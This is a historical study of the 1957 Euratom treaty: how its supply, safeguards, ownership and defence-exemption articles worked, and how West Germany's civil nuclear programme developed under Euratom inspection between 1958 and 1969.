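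American officials were easier to persuade than Mollet had implied. Spaak told them in Washington on 8 February that the decision to allow military uses was "unfortunate but politically indispensable", because it was needed to win support from the moderate right in France. Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic energy, conceded that the United States had never made Euratom's ownership an absolute condition of its help. The American argument for common ownership was therefore much weaker by the time the heads of government met in Paris on 19 and 20 February.

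Adenauer still gave way at the February conference, despite criticism in his cabinet and from the nuclear industry. In return, ownership would extend only to special fissile materials, and firms would keep an unrestricted right to use and consume what they held, subject to safety rules. The same conference settled the last disputes over the Common Market, including the place of France's overseas territories. Adenauer's concession is some of the best evidence that the link between the treaties weighed heavily with him, because in February there was no Soviet ultimatum, there was less American pressure, and the Common Market was within reach.

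On 17 January, however, Strauss and the French defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, had signed an agreement on military cooperation at Colomb-Béchar in Algeria, and the weapons talks of 1957–58 grew out of it. Adenauer could therefore still hope that France would share some of what the treaty allowed it to keep. That hope makes his concession on inspection easier to understand, though the treaty did not oblige France to fulfil it.

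France won its exemption, but its hopes for a jointly funded enrichment plant were fading. Its atomic energy commission had come round to Euratom largely because it hoped the six would help pay for one. In November 1956 the United States published low prices for enriched uranium, and some Europeans suspected it of trying to undercut them before they could start. Armand, Etzel and the Italian Francesco Giordani, whom the six had asked to plan a nuclear power programme, visited Washington early in 1957 and then advised against building a European plant for the time being. France decided to begin one on its own, at great expense. Skogmar writes that Euratom was by then losing much of its appeal for France, which had pushed hardest for it.

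The six governments signed both treaties in Rome on 25 March 1957. Segers gives 27 March, but the treaties are dated 25 March in the title of the ratification bill, which is reproduced in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schriftlicher Bericht des 3. Sonderausschusses*. In May Dulles told a West German delegation he had repeatedly warned the French that a second refusal, after the defeat of the European Defence Community, would have a "catastrophic effect" on American attitudes to Europe. The French and West German parliaments ratified the treaties by large majorities in July.

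## What the 1957 treaty controlled and what it left out

The Euratom treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. It gave Euratom three controls over nuclear materials: a supply monopoly, safeguards, and ownership of special fissile materials. The Commission, its executive, was in charge of all three. The Council, made up of ministers from the six governments, approved the detailed rules, and the Court of Justice heard disputes.

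Article 1 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957) gives the Community a commercial aim, the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries" in CVCE's copy of the English text of the time. Safeguards served that aim. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains that the founders included them mainly so that they could import nuclear material from the United States, which would sell only for civilian use and wanted to be able to trace what it sold. She adds that they were also meant to prevent Germany from developing nuclear weapons. If so, the drafters kept that purpose out of the text, because the articles on safeguards contain no ban on weapons and name no country.

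### The supply monopoly

Article 52 created an Agency, now called the Euratom Supply Agency, and gave it a right of option, or first claim, on ores, source materials (chiefly natural uranium and thorium) and special fissile materials produced in the member states. It also had the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of these materials from inside or outside the Community. The Commission appointed the Agency's head, gave it directives and could veto its decisions.

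The Agency was supposed to work as a clearing house. Users would tell it how much material they needed, in what form, at what price and for what purpose, and producers would tell it what they could offer. If orders exceeded an offer, the Agency would divide the material among users in proportion to their orders. Producers had to offer their output to the Agency before they used, moved or stockpiled it.

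Users had to state their purpose, but the Agency could rarely act on it. Article 52 forbade it to discriminate between users according to intended use, unless that use was unlawful or broke an outside supplier's conditions. If the French authorities wanted natural uranium from French mines to make a bomb, the Agency could not refuse them on that ground. It could refuse them American uranium for the same purpose, since the United States sold only for civilian use. A West German order of uranium for a weapon would presumably have counted as unlawful because of the 1954 renunciation, although Article 52 does not specify whose law applies.

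Article 66 let users buy directly from outside the Community if the Commission found that the Agency could not fill an order within a reasonable time, or could do so only at an excessive price. The permission lasted a year and was renewable while the problem continued. Users had to show the Commission their proposed contracts, and it had a month to object to any that conflicted with the treaty's aims.

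The treaty also made smaller exceptions. The Commission could exempt the small quantities that laboratories use for research. Under Article 75, a firm that sent material away for processing and took it back afterwards could make the contract itself and only had to notify the Agency. Material moved under such a contract was still subject to safeguards while it was in a member state, as was material bought under Article 66.

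The monopoly was weakest for plutonium and enriched uranium. The Agency could exercise its option on them to supply other users, build up its own stock or export them. But Article 62 let producers keep the material to meet their own needs, to store it with the Agency's authorisation, or to supply firms with direct links to them. A company that separated plutonium and had a use for it could therefore expect to keep it. Only the Agency could export the material, and it needed the Commission's authorisation to do so.

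For West Germany, the rules on agreements with outsiders probably mattered more than the option. Strauss had wanted to deal directly with the Americans and the British. West Germany could still seek American help under the treaty, but no longer without Euratom's knowledge. Under Article 73, any agreement with an outside country that included deliveries of nuclear material needed the Commission's prior consent. Under Article 103, governments had to submit their draft nuclear agreements to the Commission, which had a month to comment on clauses that would impede the treaty. A government could not conclude the agreement until it had met the Commission's objections or complied with a ruling by the Court. Older agreements, such as the research agreement that Bonn had signed with Washington in February 1956, stayed in force if the parties notified the Commission in time, but the members agreed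 to negotiate their transfer to the Community.

Bonn had wanted the supply rules to lapse after four years. Article 76 instead allowed the Council to confirm them after seven. If it did not, the members were to adopt new rules by unanimous vote on a proposal from the Commission. The drafters did not specify what would happen if the Council did neither, and the Court later had to settle the point.

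### Safeguards and declared use

Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users", in the later standard translation (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 1996). Holders must therefore use material as they declared. A government laboratory complies if it declares plutonium for a warhead and puts it into one. A firm that declares uranium as fuel for a power station but burns it in a research reactor breaks the rule, even though this brings nobody closer to a bomb.

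Article 77 therefore does not forbid weapons. Mildenstein writes at one point that the system's main goal is to ensure that nuclear materials serve only civilian purposes. Her statement elsewhere that the treaty "does not serve as a classical non-proliferation instrument" is closer to the treaty's wording.

A ban on military use could still apply to particular material. Article 77 also makes the Commission responsible for any safeguards commitments the Community has accepted in agreements with outside countries or international organisations. If the United States sold Euratom enriched uranium for peaceful use only, the Commission had to ensure that both French and German holders respected the condition. This did little to hinder a French bomb, since France had its own ore. It also gave the Commission no authority over the 1954 renunciation, which West Germany had promised to its WEU partners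 and the Community had not taken on.

The next four articles set out how the Commission would carry out its checks. Anyone who set up or ran a plant that produced, separated or used nuclear material had to declare its basic technical characteristics, so that inspectors would know where material entered, where it left and where someone might remove it. The Commission also had to approve the chemical techniques used in reprocessing plants, as far as safeguards required. The treaty required records of nuclear material, including material in transit.

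Under Article 80, the Commission could require operators to deposit surplus special fissile materials that were not in use or ready for use, either with the Agency or in a store the Commission could supervise. The Agency had to return the material without delay when its holder asked for it, which limited the article's protection against stockpiling. The Commission therefore controlled where idle plutonium was stored and had notice when someone wanted it back.

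Article 81 gave inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they needed. The Commission had to consult a government before an inspector's first visit to the country, and that consultation covered all later visits by the same person. State officials could accompany inspectors but could not delay them. If someone refused entry, the Commission could ask the President of the Court for an order, and the President had to decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission could issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Since the treaty does not require advance notice, inspectors can arrive unannounced. Mildenstein reports that they carried out 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, though they arrange most visits in advance.

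The penalties in Article 83 applied to companies and individuals. In order of severity, they were a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, outside administration for up to four months, and the withdrawal of nuclear material. An appeal suspended the penalty unless the Court ordered immediate enforcement. If a government was at fault, the Commission could set it a deadline and then take it to the Court without the preliminary steps that European law normally requires.

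The Commission has seldom punished anyone. Mildenstein lists eight sanctions, the latest from 2006. Seven were warnings. In the other case, in 1990, the Commission placed a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration. The Commission has never withdrawn material. The number of cases alone doesn't show whether operators have mostly complied or the Commission has been reluctant to use its heavier penalties.

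### How inspectors account for plutonium

Safeguards depend on a form of bookkeeping called material accounting. The European Commission's current rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), divide plants into areas where operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. The book inventory is the last measured stock, plus what has since come in, minus what has gone out. The physical inventory is what operators find when they measure the stock again. The difference between the two is called "material unaccounted for".

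A reprocessing plant that starts the year with 10 kilograms of plutonium, separates 200 and ships 190 has a book inventory of 20 kilograms. If the operator measures the stock and finds 19.2, then 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the gap may be a measurement error. If the plant measures the 200 kilograms it separates to within 1 per cent, the true figure could be up to 2 kilograms higher or lower, which is more than enough to explain the shortfall.

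How much the errors matter depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose the plant handles its 200 kilograms in 100 batches of 2 kilograms and typically misjudges each by 1 per cent, or 20 grams. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 200 grams (20 grams times the square root of 100). But if one badly calibrated instrument overstates every batch by 1 per cent, the errors add up to 2 kilograms. Inspectors therefore need to check the operator's instruments as well as its records.

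To judge whether 2 kilograms is a dangerous amount, inspectors need to know how much material a bomb requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide inspection body founded in 1957, later set "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, more than the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb, because it allows for losses during manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

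| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Metallic uranium, enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

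At the plant in the example, someone who hid a loss of 2 kilograms a year in the measurement error would need four years to collect a significant quantity. At a plant four times the size, the same 1 per cent error would amount to 8 kilograms, a full significant quantity, in one year. Inspectors also can't raise the alarm at every ordinary error. If the standard error of the yearly balance is 2 kilograms and they accept a false alarm one year in twenty, a loss must reach about 6.6 kilograms before they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Accounting alone therefore works well at small plants but poorly at large ones.

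According to the IAEA, a dishonest operator can also understate production, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace real fuel elements with dummies. Inspectors use seals and cameras to make this harder.

The conversion times also limited what the treaty's procedures could achieve. These times assume that a government has already built and tested everything else it needs, which is demanding. But a government that had done so and held plutonium metal could finish the metal parts in little more than a week. The Court could have ordered an inspection in that time, although the Commission would have had much more trouble imposing a penalty and defending it on appeal.

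### Community ownership

Articles 86 and 87 contain the compromise the heads of government reached in February 1957. The Community owned special fissile materials, while ownership of natural uranium and ores depended on national law. Holders of the Community's material had an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards, the Agency's option and health rules. The translation CVCE reproduces uses "the widest rights" instead of the later translation's "the unlimited right", but the two mean much the same in practice.

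Holders were also in much the same financial position as owners. The Agency kept an account of all special fissile materials on the Community's behalf. If a plant produced plutonium worth a million marks, the Community became the owner of the plutonium and owed the plant a million. When the plant kept the plutonium for its own use, it owed the Community a million, so the two entries cancelled out. If the price of plutonium later changed, the plant took the gain or loss.

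German industry had fought this rule, but the final text placed little burden on firms. The rule did strengthen the Community's legal position, because if the Commission withdrew plutonium from an offender, it would be recovering the Community's own property. Mildenstein notes that in 1978 the Court ruled that any loss or misuse of the materials necessarily concerns the Community because it owns them. But ownership did not help detect a diversion or limit how much plutonium a country could accumulate.

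### The defence exemption

Article 84 forbids discrimination in safeguards based on the intended use of the material. But under an exemption that France had won, safeguards may not extend to material for defence requirements while it is being specially processed for that purpose, or afterwards, once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

Under the article's text, any member could claim the exemption. The article mentions neither France nor West Germany and does not distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons, a distinction that entered international law only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The exemption also covers more than weapons, since naval reactor fuel serves a defence requirement too. West Germany could in principle have claimed it for a nuclear-powered ship, although the WEU would first have had to relax its limits on larger West German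 warships.

The exemption is narrow in another respect. It covers materials, not whole plants, and it starts only when the special processing does. Read strictly, this would have let inspectors follow uranium through a French reactor and reprocessing plant, even if everyone knew the plutonium would go into a bomb, until someone began to prepare the plutonium for military use.

The present rules are more lenient toward France. The European Commission's regulation exempts installations, or parts of them, that the "nuclear-weapon Member State", defined as France, has assigned to defence. Where a French plant handles both civil and military material, the Commission and France agree on special procedures, and inspectors may still check the civil material. The regulation makes no such allowance for any other member state.

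In 2005 the Court of Justice went further and held that military activities fall outside the treaty altogether. The Commission had complained that Britain had not supplied data on the disposal of radioactive waste from Jason, a reactor that the Ministry of Defence ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Commission argued that radiation from a military reactor was as dangerous to the public as any other. The Court rejected the complaint. It reasoned that the drafters had put a general exception for national defence in the Common Market treaty but not in the Euratom treaty, and so could not have meant the Euratom treaty to cover defence. On this reading, Article 84 merely confirms a limit that existed anyway. But the case concerned waste, and the Court ruled almost half a century after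 the negotiations, so the ruling is poor evidence of what the six thought they were signing.

The exemption also affects ownership. Under Article 86, the Community owns special fissile materials only if they are "subject to the safeguards" of the treaty. Once plutonium leaves safeguards for the armed forces, the Community loses its title along with its right to inspect, so France did not need a separate exemption from Community ownership.

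The supply chapter has no matching clause. Read literally, the chapter required even the producer of plutonium for the French bomb to offer that plutonium to the Agency. The offer would have been little more than a formality, because Article 62 let producers keep the material they needed for their own use. Since the 2005 judgment, it has also been doubtful that the obligation applies to military material at all.

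### Ten kilograms of plutonium

Under Euratom, a West German plant could lawfully separate 10 kilograms of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a year, enough for one bomb by the IAEA's later measure. The terms that Adenauer had accepted for the European Defence Community in 1952 would have allowed that much only over twenty years. Euratom required the operator to declare the plant's design and obtain approval for its chemical process beforehand (Article 78), and to record the plutonium it produced (Article 79).

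The plutonium now belongs to the Community (Article 86). The operator must offer it to the Agency (Article 57), but may keep it because it is needed as fuel for an experimental reactor (Article 62). The operator declares this use, and inspectors can check that the plutonium is used as declared (Articles 77 and 81). If the operator needs only 6 of the 10 kilograms for now, the Commission can require it to deposit the other 4 (Article 80), and the operator can later ask for them back.

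If the government in Bonn wanted the plutonium for a bomb, it could take it secretly while the operator continued to declare it as reactor fuel. That would be a diversion under Article 77, and a loss of all 10 kilograms would be far too large to hide in the measurement error of a plant this size. The Commission could then order the return of any remaining material and bring West Germany before the Court.

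The government could also have acted openly by declaring that it wanted the plutonium for defence. The safeguards chapter does not forbid a holder to change its declared use. Once the special processing began, inspections would have ended under Article 84 and the Community's ownership under Article 86. West Germany would have complied with the Euratom treaty throughout, but it would have broken its 1954 promise, and its allies would have known from the declaration.

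In France, the same 10 kilograms are subject to the same articles. The operator declares its plant, keeps its records, offers the plutonium to the Agency and lets the inspectors in. The French government then assigns the plutonium to its armed forces, and when the special processing begins, safeguards and Community ownership end. France has made no promise comparable to Adenauer's, so it may build the bomb.

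The two cases differ only when the government turns the plutonium into a weapon. Euratom's rules are identical for both countries, but they had unequal effects because West Germany had already agreed, in the Paris Agreements of 1954, not to make nuclear weapons, which is the activity the exemption protected.

Euratom made the 1954 promise harder to evade. Since the promise did not cover civil nuclear work, the WEU had little reason to look inside a West German reprocessing plant. Euratom's inspectors could look inside but had no authority to enforce the promise. Together, the two treaties meant that a West German government that wanted a bomb would have had to deceive the inspectors or openly break its promise. Without Euratom, it could have collected plutonium in a civil plant, and no common European body would have checked its records.

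Both treaties left West Germany one route to a nuclear weapon, because Adenauer's promise applied only on West German territory. If the plant sold its 10 kilograms of plutonium to a French buyer through the Agency, the Agency could not object to a military purpose unless the plutonium came from fuel that an outside supplier had sold for peaceful use. The exemption would apply in France, where French and German engineers could build a weapon together. The 1954 definition covered material especially designed for a weapon, so the plant would have had to produce the plutonium for ordinary civil reasons. This reading of the texts does not account for how the other allies would have reacted, but it suggests why cooperation with France could appeal to Adenauer as a way to keep the nuclear option open.

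### What West Germany could still build

The treaty controlled materials much more tightly than the ability to make them. It set no limit on the size or number of reactors or on stocks of plutonium. A member could enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel if it declared the plant and let inspectors in. It could also train the chemists and engineers a weapons programme would need.

Article 77 applied Euratom's safeguards only to ores, source materials and special fissile materials. Calculations for a weapon design, tests with conventional explosives and work on detonators can be done without these materials, so Euratom's inspectors had no right to examine them. Any check on weapon parts in West Germany fell to the Western European Union (WEU).

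Secret plants were another weakness. Inspectors compared an operator's declarations with what they found, which works only for declared plants. Mildenstein writes that Euratom does not routinely use methods that could reveal undeclared work, such as testing for traces of radioactivity around a site. A large secret programme would still have been difficult to run in West Germany, because it would have needed uranium, and Euratom also controlled ores and imports.

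The treaty did little to help members acquire the most sensitive technology together. It allowed the Community to set up Joint Enterprises, which could have included a common enrichment plant. The Council could approve most of the terms with 12 of its 17 weighted votes, but any contribution from Community funds required unanimity. West Germany could therefore block Community funding for the plant France had wanted, and it remained free to develop enrichment on its own, under inspection.

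## West Germany's nuclear programme under Euratom inspection, 1958–1969

France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, while it was a member of Euratom. The test broke no Euratom rule, and the Commission did not set up its inspectorate until May of that year. The treaty also did not stop the nuclear weapons talks that West Germany, France and Italy had discreetly begun in 1957. According to Schwarz, de Gaulle abruptly ended them after he took office in June 1958.

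### The first inspections

The Commission first put the treaty's rules on plant declarations and records into effect through two regulations, the first adopted in 1959. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001) describes a system of monthly inventories, starting at the mine, in which officials compared what one operator reported sending with what the next reported receiving. The Commission also wrote special provisions for particular plants and, unlike the IAEA, could impose them without negotiating.

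By the end of 1960 inspectors had visited every member state that had nuclear installations. They had little to inspect. In the 1960s the system covered 29 working mines and about 140 installations, few of them power stations, and at first the Commission had only about 350 monthly inventories and balance sheets to check. Euratom's *Fifth General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1962) puts the six countries' total nuclear generating capacity in December 1961 at 73 megawatts, less than that of one ordinary coal-fired power station.

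As far as anyone has disclosed, the Commission found only bad bookkeeping. Ozga writes that in the early years some firms filed late or incomplete reports and others filed none. No West German diversion from this period has come to light. This is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors looked only at declared plants, and West Germany did not yet have a plant that could separate plutonium on an industrial scale, so there was little bomb material in the country to divert.

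The serious dispute was with France. The Commission's 1962 report mentioned "certain differences of opinion" over safeguards in what it called very limited cases, and expected to settle them. The cases were few but important. Ozga explains that the Commission had asked to inspect every French nuclear installation except those that manufactured weapons. The Commission saw the fuel cycle as a single track from the mine onwards, and held that the defence exemption began only when material was being specially processed for defence. France replied that the exemption covered the whole cycle if the purpose was a bomb. In 1961 it refused to let inspectors check military production at Marcoule, where its reactors made plutonium, or at Pierrelatte, where it was building an enrichment plant.

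The wording of Article 84 supported the Commission's reading better than France's, but France got its way, which left the other members with less information. If inspectors had followed French plutonium until it went into warhead production, the Commission would have known roughly how much France had for bombs. American officials had expected that when they accepted the exemption in 1956 and 1957, and some of them assumed that Euratom would also see French weapons research. During the treaty negotiations the Dutch had warned that a military programme outside Euratom would "break down the whole conception of control". The French refusal made little difference to inspections in West Germany, though, because West Germany could not claim that any of its plants was part of a weapons programme.

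### American fuel and European inspectors

The United States normally did its own checks that other countries were using American nuclear material peacefully. Its agreements with individual countries gave American officials access to operating records and to any place they needed to see. But when it negotiated an agreement with Euratom in 1958, Euratom would not accept American inspectors. The agreement was for a joint programme of American-type power reactors in Europe, with a target of about 1,000 megawatts by 1963.

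Some of the European objections were about status. Monnet had called it "intolerable" that Europe should be under control when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada were not, and Euratom wanted terms like those the Americans gave Britain and Canada. Companies also feared that foreign inspectors would learn their commercial secrets. Inspection by the IAEA was even less welcome. Kohnstamm, Monnet's former aide and by then a Euratom official, told the Americans that it would bring people from the Soviet bloc into the heart of Europe.

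American officials could see that letting Euratom inspect American material would mean abandoning their rule that someone outside the receiving country must inspect it, and that Japan and others would ask for the same treatment. But the negotiators from the US Atomic Energy Commission were convinced that Euratom would otherwise break off the talks, so they gave in. They also gave up the rights to restrict transfers between member states and to approve reprocessing in advance. These terms were looser than the ones West Germany had accepted for its research reactors in 1956, when it agreed to return used American fuel. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, complained that the United States now sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

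In exchange, Euratom adopted most of the American rules on plant designs, records, reports and access. It agreed not to export the material without American permission, and it promised frequent consultation and reciprocal visits so that each side could check that the other's system worked. On paper, the Americans could still check Euratom's inspections, though they could no longer inspect the plants themselves.

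According to Ozga's account, which draws on American files from 1959 to 1964, Euratom tried to confine the American evaluation of its safeguards to Euratom headquarters. The Americans could discuss inspection techniques there, but they could not read the inspection reports or the plant records. Euratom also refused to let them check the material in a plant against the figures in its books, arguing that such visits would infringe Euratom's sovereignty. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge whether Euratom's safeguards were effective.

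This arrangement meant that for most of the decade no outsider could confirm what Euratom reported about West German plants, but it does not show that the safeguards were poor. Euratom had a legitimate interest in protecting firms' secrets, and a British diplomat in Washington thought the arrangement safe enough because the countries involved were "worthy of trust" and the system had plenty of built-in checks. The United States gave its other customers no such concession. According to the IAEA, in the mid-1960s the United States gave the agency the job of safeguarding American nuclear exports outside Europe. *Euratom and the IAEA* (Krige 2015) describes Euratom's right of "self-inspection" as a burden on the IAEA for many years.

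### The WEU never inspected the ban

The Americans had another reason for confidence in 1958. According to an Atomic Energy Commission paper, control in Western Europe was complete because the Western European Union (WEU) would take over when someone began to make a weapon, which was where Euratom's control stopped. In West Germany's case, the WEU's role mattered most, because only the WEU had the right to look for weapon parts.

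The WEU had an Arms Control Agency for the purpose. It was meant to receive reports on production and stocks and to check them with multinational teams that had unlimited access to sites and records, but Ozga writes that it never became fully operational. Member governments did not ratify the legal instruments that would have let it inspect without consent, so it could carry out only limited "control exercises". They also denied it the money to recruit nuclear experts, and without them it had to accept what governments reported about their own stocks.

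France had insisted on the ban on German weapons in 1954, but it did much to leave that ban without inspectors by protecting its own nuclear programme. It regarded the WEU rules as discriminatory because they exempted Britain, and it refused to allow inspections of its programme. When it began to produce nuclear weapons, it did not notify the WEU, although the WEU Council was supposed to set the size of its stocks. Ozga does not say which governments withheld the money for nuclear experts, but France had the clearest motive, since an agency able to search German laboratories for weapon parts could also have counted French warheads.

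Euratom took over nuclear inspection instead, but it inspected only materials. As a result, no international inspector with both the authority and the expertise was looking for West German weapon parts.

The only numerical limit on civil work had also gone. Ozga traces the 3.5-kilogram ceiling to a letter that Adenauer sent the British foreign secretary on 16 November 1954. Eden almost certainly meant this ceiling when he referred to a civil undertaking in the Commons eight days later. If the ceiling ran for only two years, as Morel reported, it lapsed before West Germany had built a reactor of its own.

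### The supply pool loses its purpose

The treaty's drafters had expected energy and uranium to be scarce, and a supply monopoly makes most sense in a shortage. In May 1957 Armand, Etzel and Giordani, the three experts whom the six governments had asked to plan a nuclear programme, published *Ziele und Aufgaben für Euratom*. They expected the six countries' energy imports to double in ten years, with most of the increase being oil from the Middle East. They proposed 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967, two and a half times the total in the national plans.

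At the end of 1961 the Community had 73 megawatts, about half of one per cent of that target, and the Commission's own experts now forecast 1,600 for 1966. Coal and oil had become plentiful again soon after the Suez crisis. In *A politically-tinted rationality*, a study of British policy towards Euratom, Elli dates this change in the energy market to 1958 and adds that rising interest rates badly hurt nuclear stations, because capital made up about two thirds of the cost of their electricity. Even Étienne Hirsch, who became Euratom's president in 1959, said there was no case for building nuclear stations.

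Uranium became plentiful too. The United States and Britain, which had bought most of the world's output for their weapons, began to cut their purchases at the end of the 1950s. Prices fell, and the Supply Agency had little need to ration. From 1960 its rules let buyers and sellers of natural uranium negotiate terms directly when supply was ample, and the Agency then concluded the contract. German industry had fought hard against the Agency's monopoly in 1956 but now found it tolerable.

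Enriched uranium was different, because the Community had none of its own to share. The Commission acknowledged in its 1962 report that it depended on outside sources, which in practice meant the United States. The Americans had cut their export price so sharply that, in Elli's judgement, they left Euratom little scope. The low price helped to sell American reactors, and Ozga agrees with the Europeans who suspected that it was also meant to discourage them from building enrichment plants. Only France went ahead, at Pierrelatte, where it wanted the uranium for bombs and cost mattered less. Enrichment, the most sensitive technology in the field, therefore stayed out of the pool.

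The members spent most of their nuclear research money at home. Euratom had 215 million units of account, each worth a dollar, for its first five years of research, and by March 1962 it employed 1,977 people. One of its largest projects was ORGEL, a heavy-water reactor. France was then starting a heavy-water power station in Brittany, and West Germany was building another at Karlsruhe. The six member governments were thus funding three programmes to develop broadly similar reactors. Critics also accused France of limiting the number of scientists it made available to Euratom.

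De Gaulle disliked any European body with powers of its own. He refused Hirsch a second term, and in January 1962 Pierre Chatenet, de Gaulle's former interior minister, took over as president. France had already begun testing the supply rules in 1959, when it tried to sell nuclear material to Denmark and Sweden without safeguards. It held that non-proliferation was a matter of national foreign policy in which the Commission had no part. The Commission insisted on conditions of use and prevented French deals with Sweden and Canada, but France still reached an arrangement with South Africa. When Euratom's second research programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on a third and carried on from year to year.

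By then the supply rules were in doubt. The seven years set by Article 76 ended in January 1965, and the Council neither confirmed the rules nor adopted new ones. France concluded that the old rules had lapsed and that its atomic energy commission could trade without the Agency. This was a reversal, since France had demanded the Agency's monopoly in 1956 and Bonn had wanted it to expire.

The Commission took France to the Court of Justice, which ruled against France on 14 December 1971 in *Commission v France* (Case 7/71). The Court read Article 76 as a way of replacing the rules, so the old ones stayed in force until new ones were ready. It also argued more generally that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, and that they could take those powers back only if the treaty expressly said so. The Council could not abolish the supply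 monopoly by failing to act. The ruling preserved the monopoly in law but did not give it a larger role in a market where buyers could find uranium easily.

Skogmar concludes that governments only partly carried out the Euratom compromise, and the supply chapter is the best example. Safeguards were useful even without a supply shortage and did not depend on members wanting to build anything together. They were therefore the part of the treaty that continued to affect West Germany as its own programme grew.

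### What West Germany built

West Germany's first reactors of its own design used heavy water. A reactor needs something to slow down its neutrons, and heavy water does this while absorbing very few of them, so the reactor can run on natural uranium. Ordinary water absorbs more, so light-water reactors need enriched fuel, which in practice meant American fuel. Heavy-water reactors also make more plutonium for the heat they produce. Both properties make them attractive to a country that wants an independent power industry or a bomb.

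| Facility | Type | Dates | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR2, Karlsruhe | Heavy-water research reactor | Started March 1961 | 12 megawatts of heat, raised to 44 in 1966 |
| MZFR, Karlsruhe | Heavy-water power reactor | Started 1965 | 200 megawatts of heat, 50 of electricity |
| Gundremmingen | Light-water power station | Built 1962–66 | 237 megawatts of electricity |
| Niederaichbach | Heavy-water power station cooled by gas | Built 1966–72, closed 1974 | 316 megawatts of heat, 100 of electricity |
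| Reprocessing plant, Karlsruhe | Separation of plutonium from used fuel | Built 1967–71 | About 35 tonnes of used fuel a year |

The reactor figures come from Kollert (2000), *Atomtechnik als Instrument westdeutscher Nachkriegs-Außenpolitik*, a study of military motives in the West German programme. After its enlargement, FR2 could nominally make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. In the mid-1960s British and American analysts estimated that it could make enough for half a bomb a year, which fits its original 12 megawatts better. The MZFR could make between 15 and 44 kilograms, depending on how long the operators left the fuel in. Its heat output of 200 megawatts was more than 130 times the maximum that Adenauer's 1952 undertakings would have allowed for a reactor.

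West Germany could not separate the plutonium from these reactors in quantity until the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant opened in 1971. Over its working life the plant recovered about 5.5 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of fuel, so at full capacity it would have separated nearly 200 kilograms a year, or 24 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

West Germany was also working on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins a uranium compound so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, and it needs far less electricity than the American method. Centrifuges can be small and a plant can grow by stages, which makes enrichment affordable for a medium-sized country and easier to hide. The company Degussa was developing them in the late 1950s. In July 1960 the American government pressed Adenauer to stop the work. His government made the research secret but continued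 it, and in 1970 West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to build centrifuge plants together. Euratom could do little about centrifuges at the research stage, because experiments need very little uranium.

### Kollert's case for a military purpose

Kollert thinks the West German government chose its first reactors for their plutonium and used civil research as cover. He does not claim that anyone ordered a bomb. On his account, the government at first wanted the means to produce weapons. After 1960, he argues, it settled for a civil industry advanced enough to switch to weapons if a government wished, a policy he calls "latent proliferation".

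Kollert's best example is the MZFR, a reactor designed by Siemens. In February 1959 Siemens recommended it to the atomic ministry as the cheapest way to produce plutonium quickly. According to Kollert, the expert committee that chose the design compared the quantity, quality and cost of the plutonium each reactor would make, and ignored the reactors' merits as power stations.

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the less suitable its plutonium is for bombs, because some of the plutonium-239 captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons of its own and can set off a bomb too early. Bomb-makers therefore remove the fuel early, while electricity companies leave it in to get as much heat from it as possible. In December 1961 another committee passed a recommendation by its chairman, Alfred Boettcher of Degussa, to remove the first five or six loads of MZFR fuel after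 only 500 megawatt-days per tonne. This would have yielded 25 to 30 kilograms of nearly pure plutonium-239. Assuming the reactor produced a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, each load would have lasted only about a month at full power, which makes no sense for producing electricity.

The reactor also had a 26-tonne machine, costing about 20 million marks, that could change fuel while the reactor was running. Operators could take fuel out early and often without a shutdown that outsiders might notice. Siemens's chief reactor physicist questioned the expense in print in 1962. Kollert writes that the defence ministry secretly paid for the whole reactor, which cost an estimated 100 million marks. He relies on the testimony of a physicist from the period and on a June 1961 letter in which Strauss, then defence minister, told the atomic minister that he would keep finding money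 for projects of special interest to defence. Kollert also describes a draft nuclear physics programme written for the defence ministry in 1958, with "plutonium production for civil reactor purposes" as its suggested civil description.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Boettcher said the plutonium was for research, and experiments for fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium, can use more than a hundred kilograms. Many engineers also expected, wrongly, that plutonium would become an ordinary fuel. When the physicist Heinz Maier-Leibnitz asked a committee in July 1957 why it needed so much plutonium, his colleagues answered that it was the only economic choice. Kollert treats the reply as an evasion, but Euratom also expected in 1962 that plutonium would gradually displace enriched uranium in ordinary reactors. It was founding an institute at Karlsruhe to study the subject.

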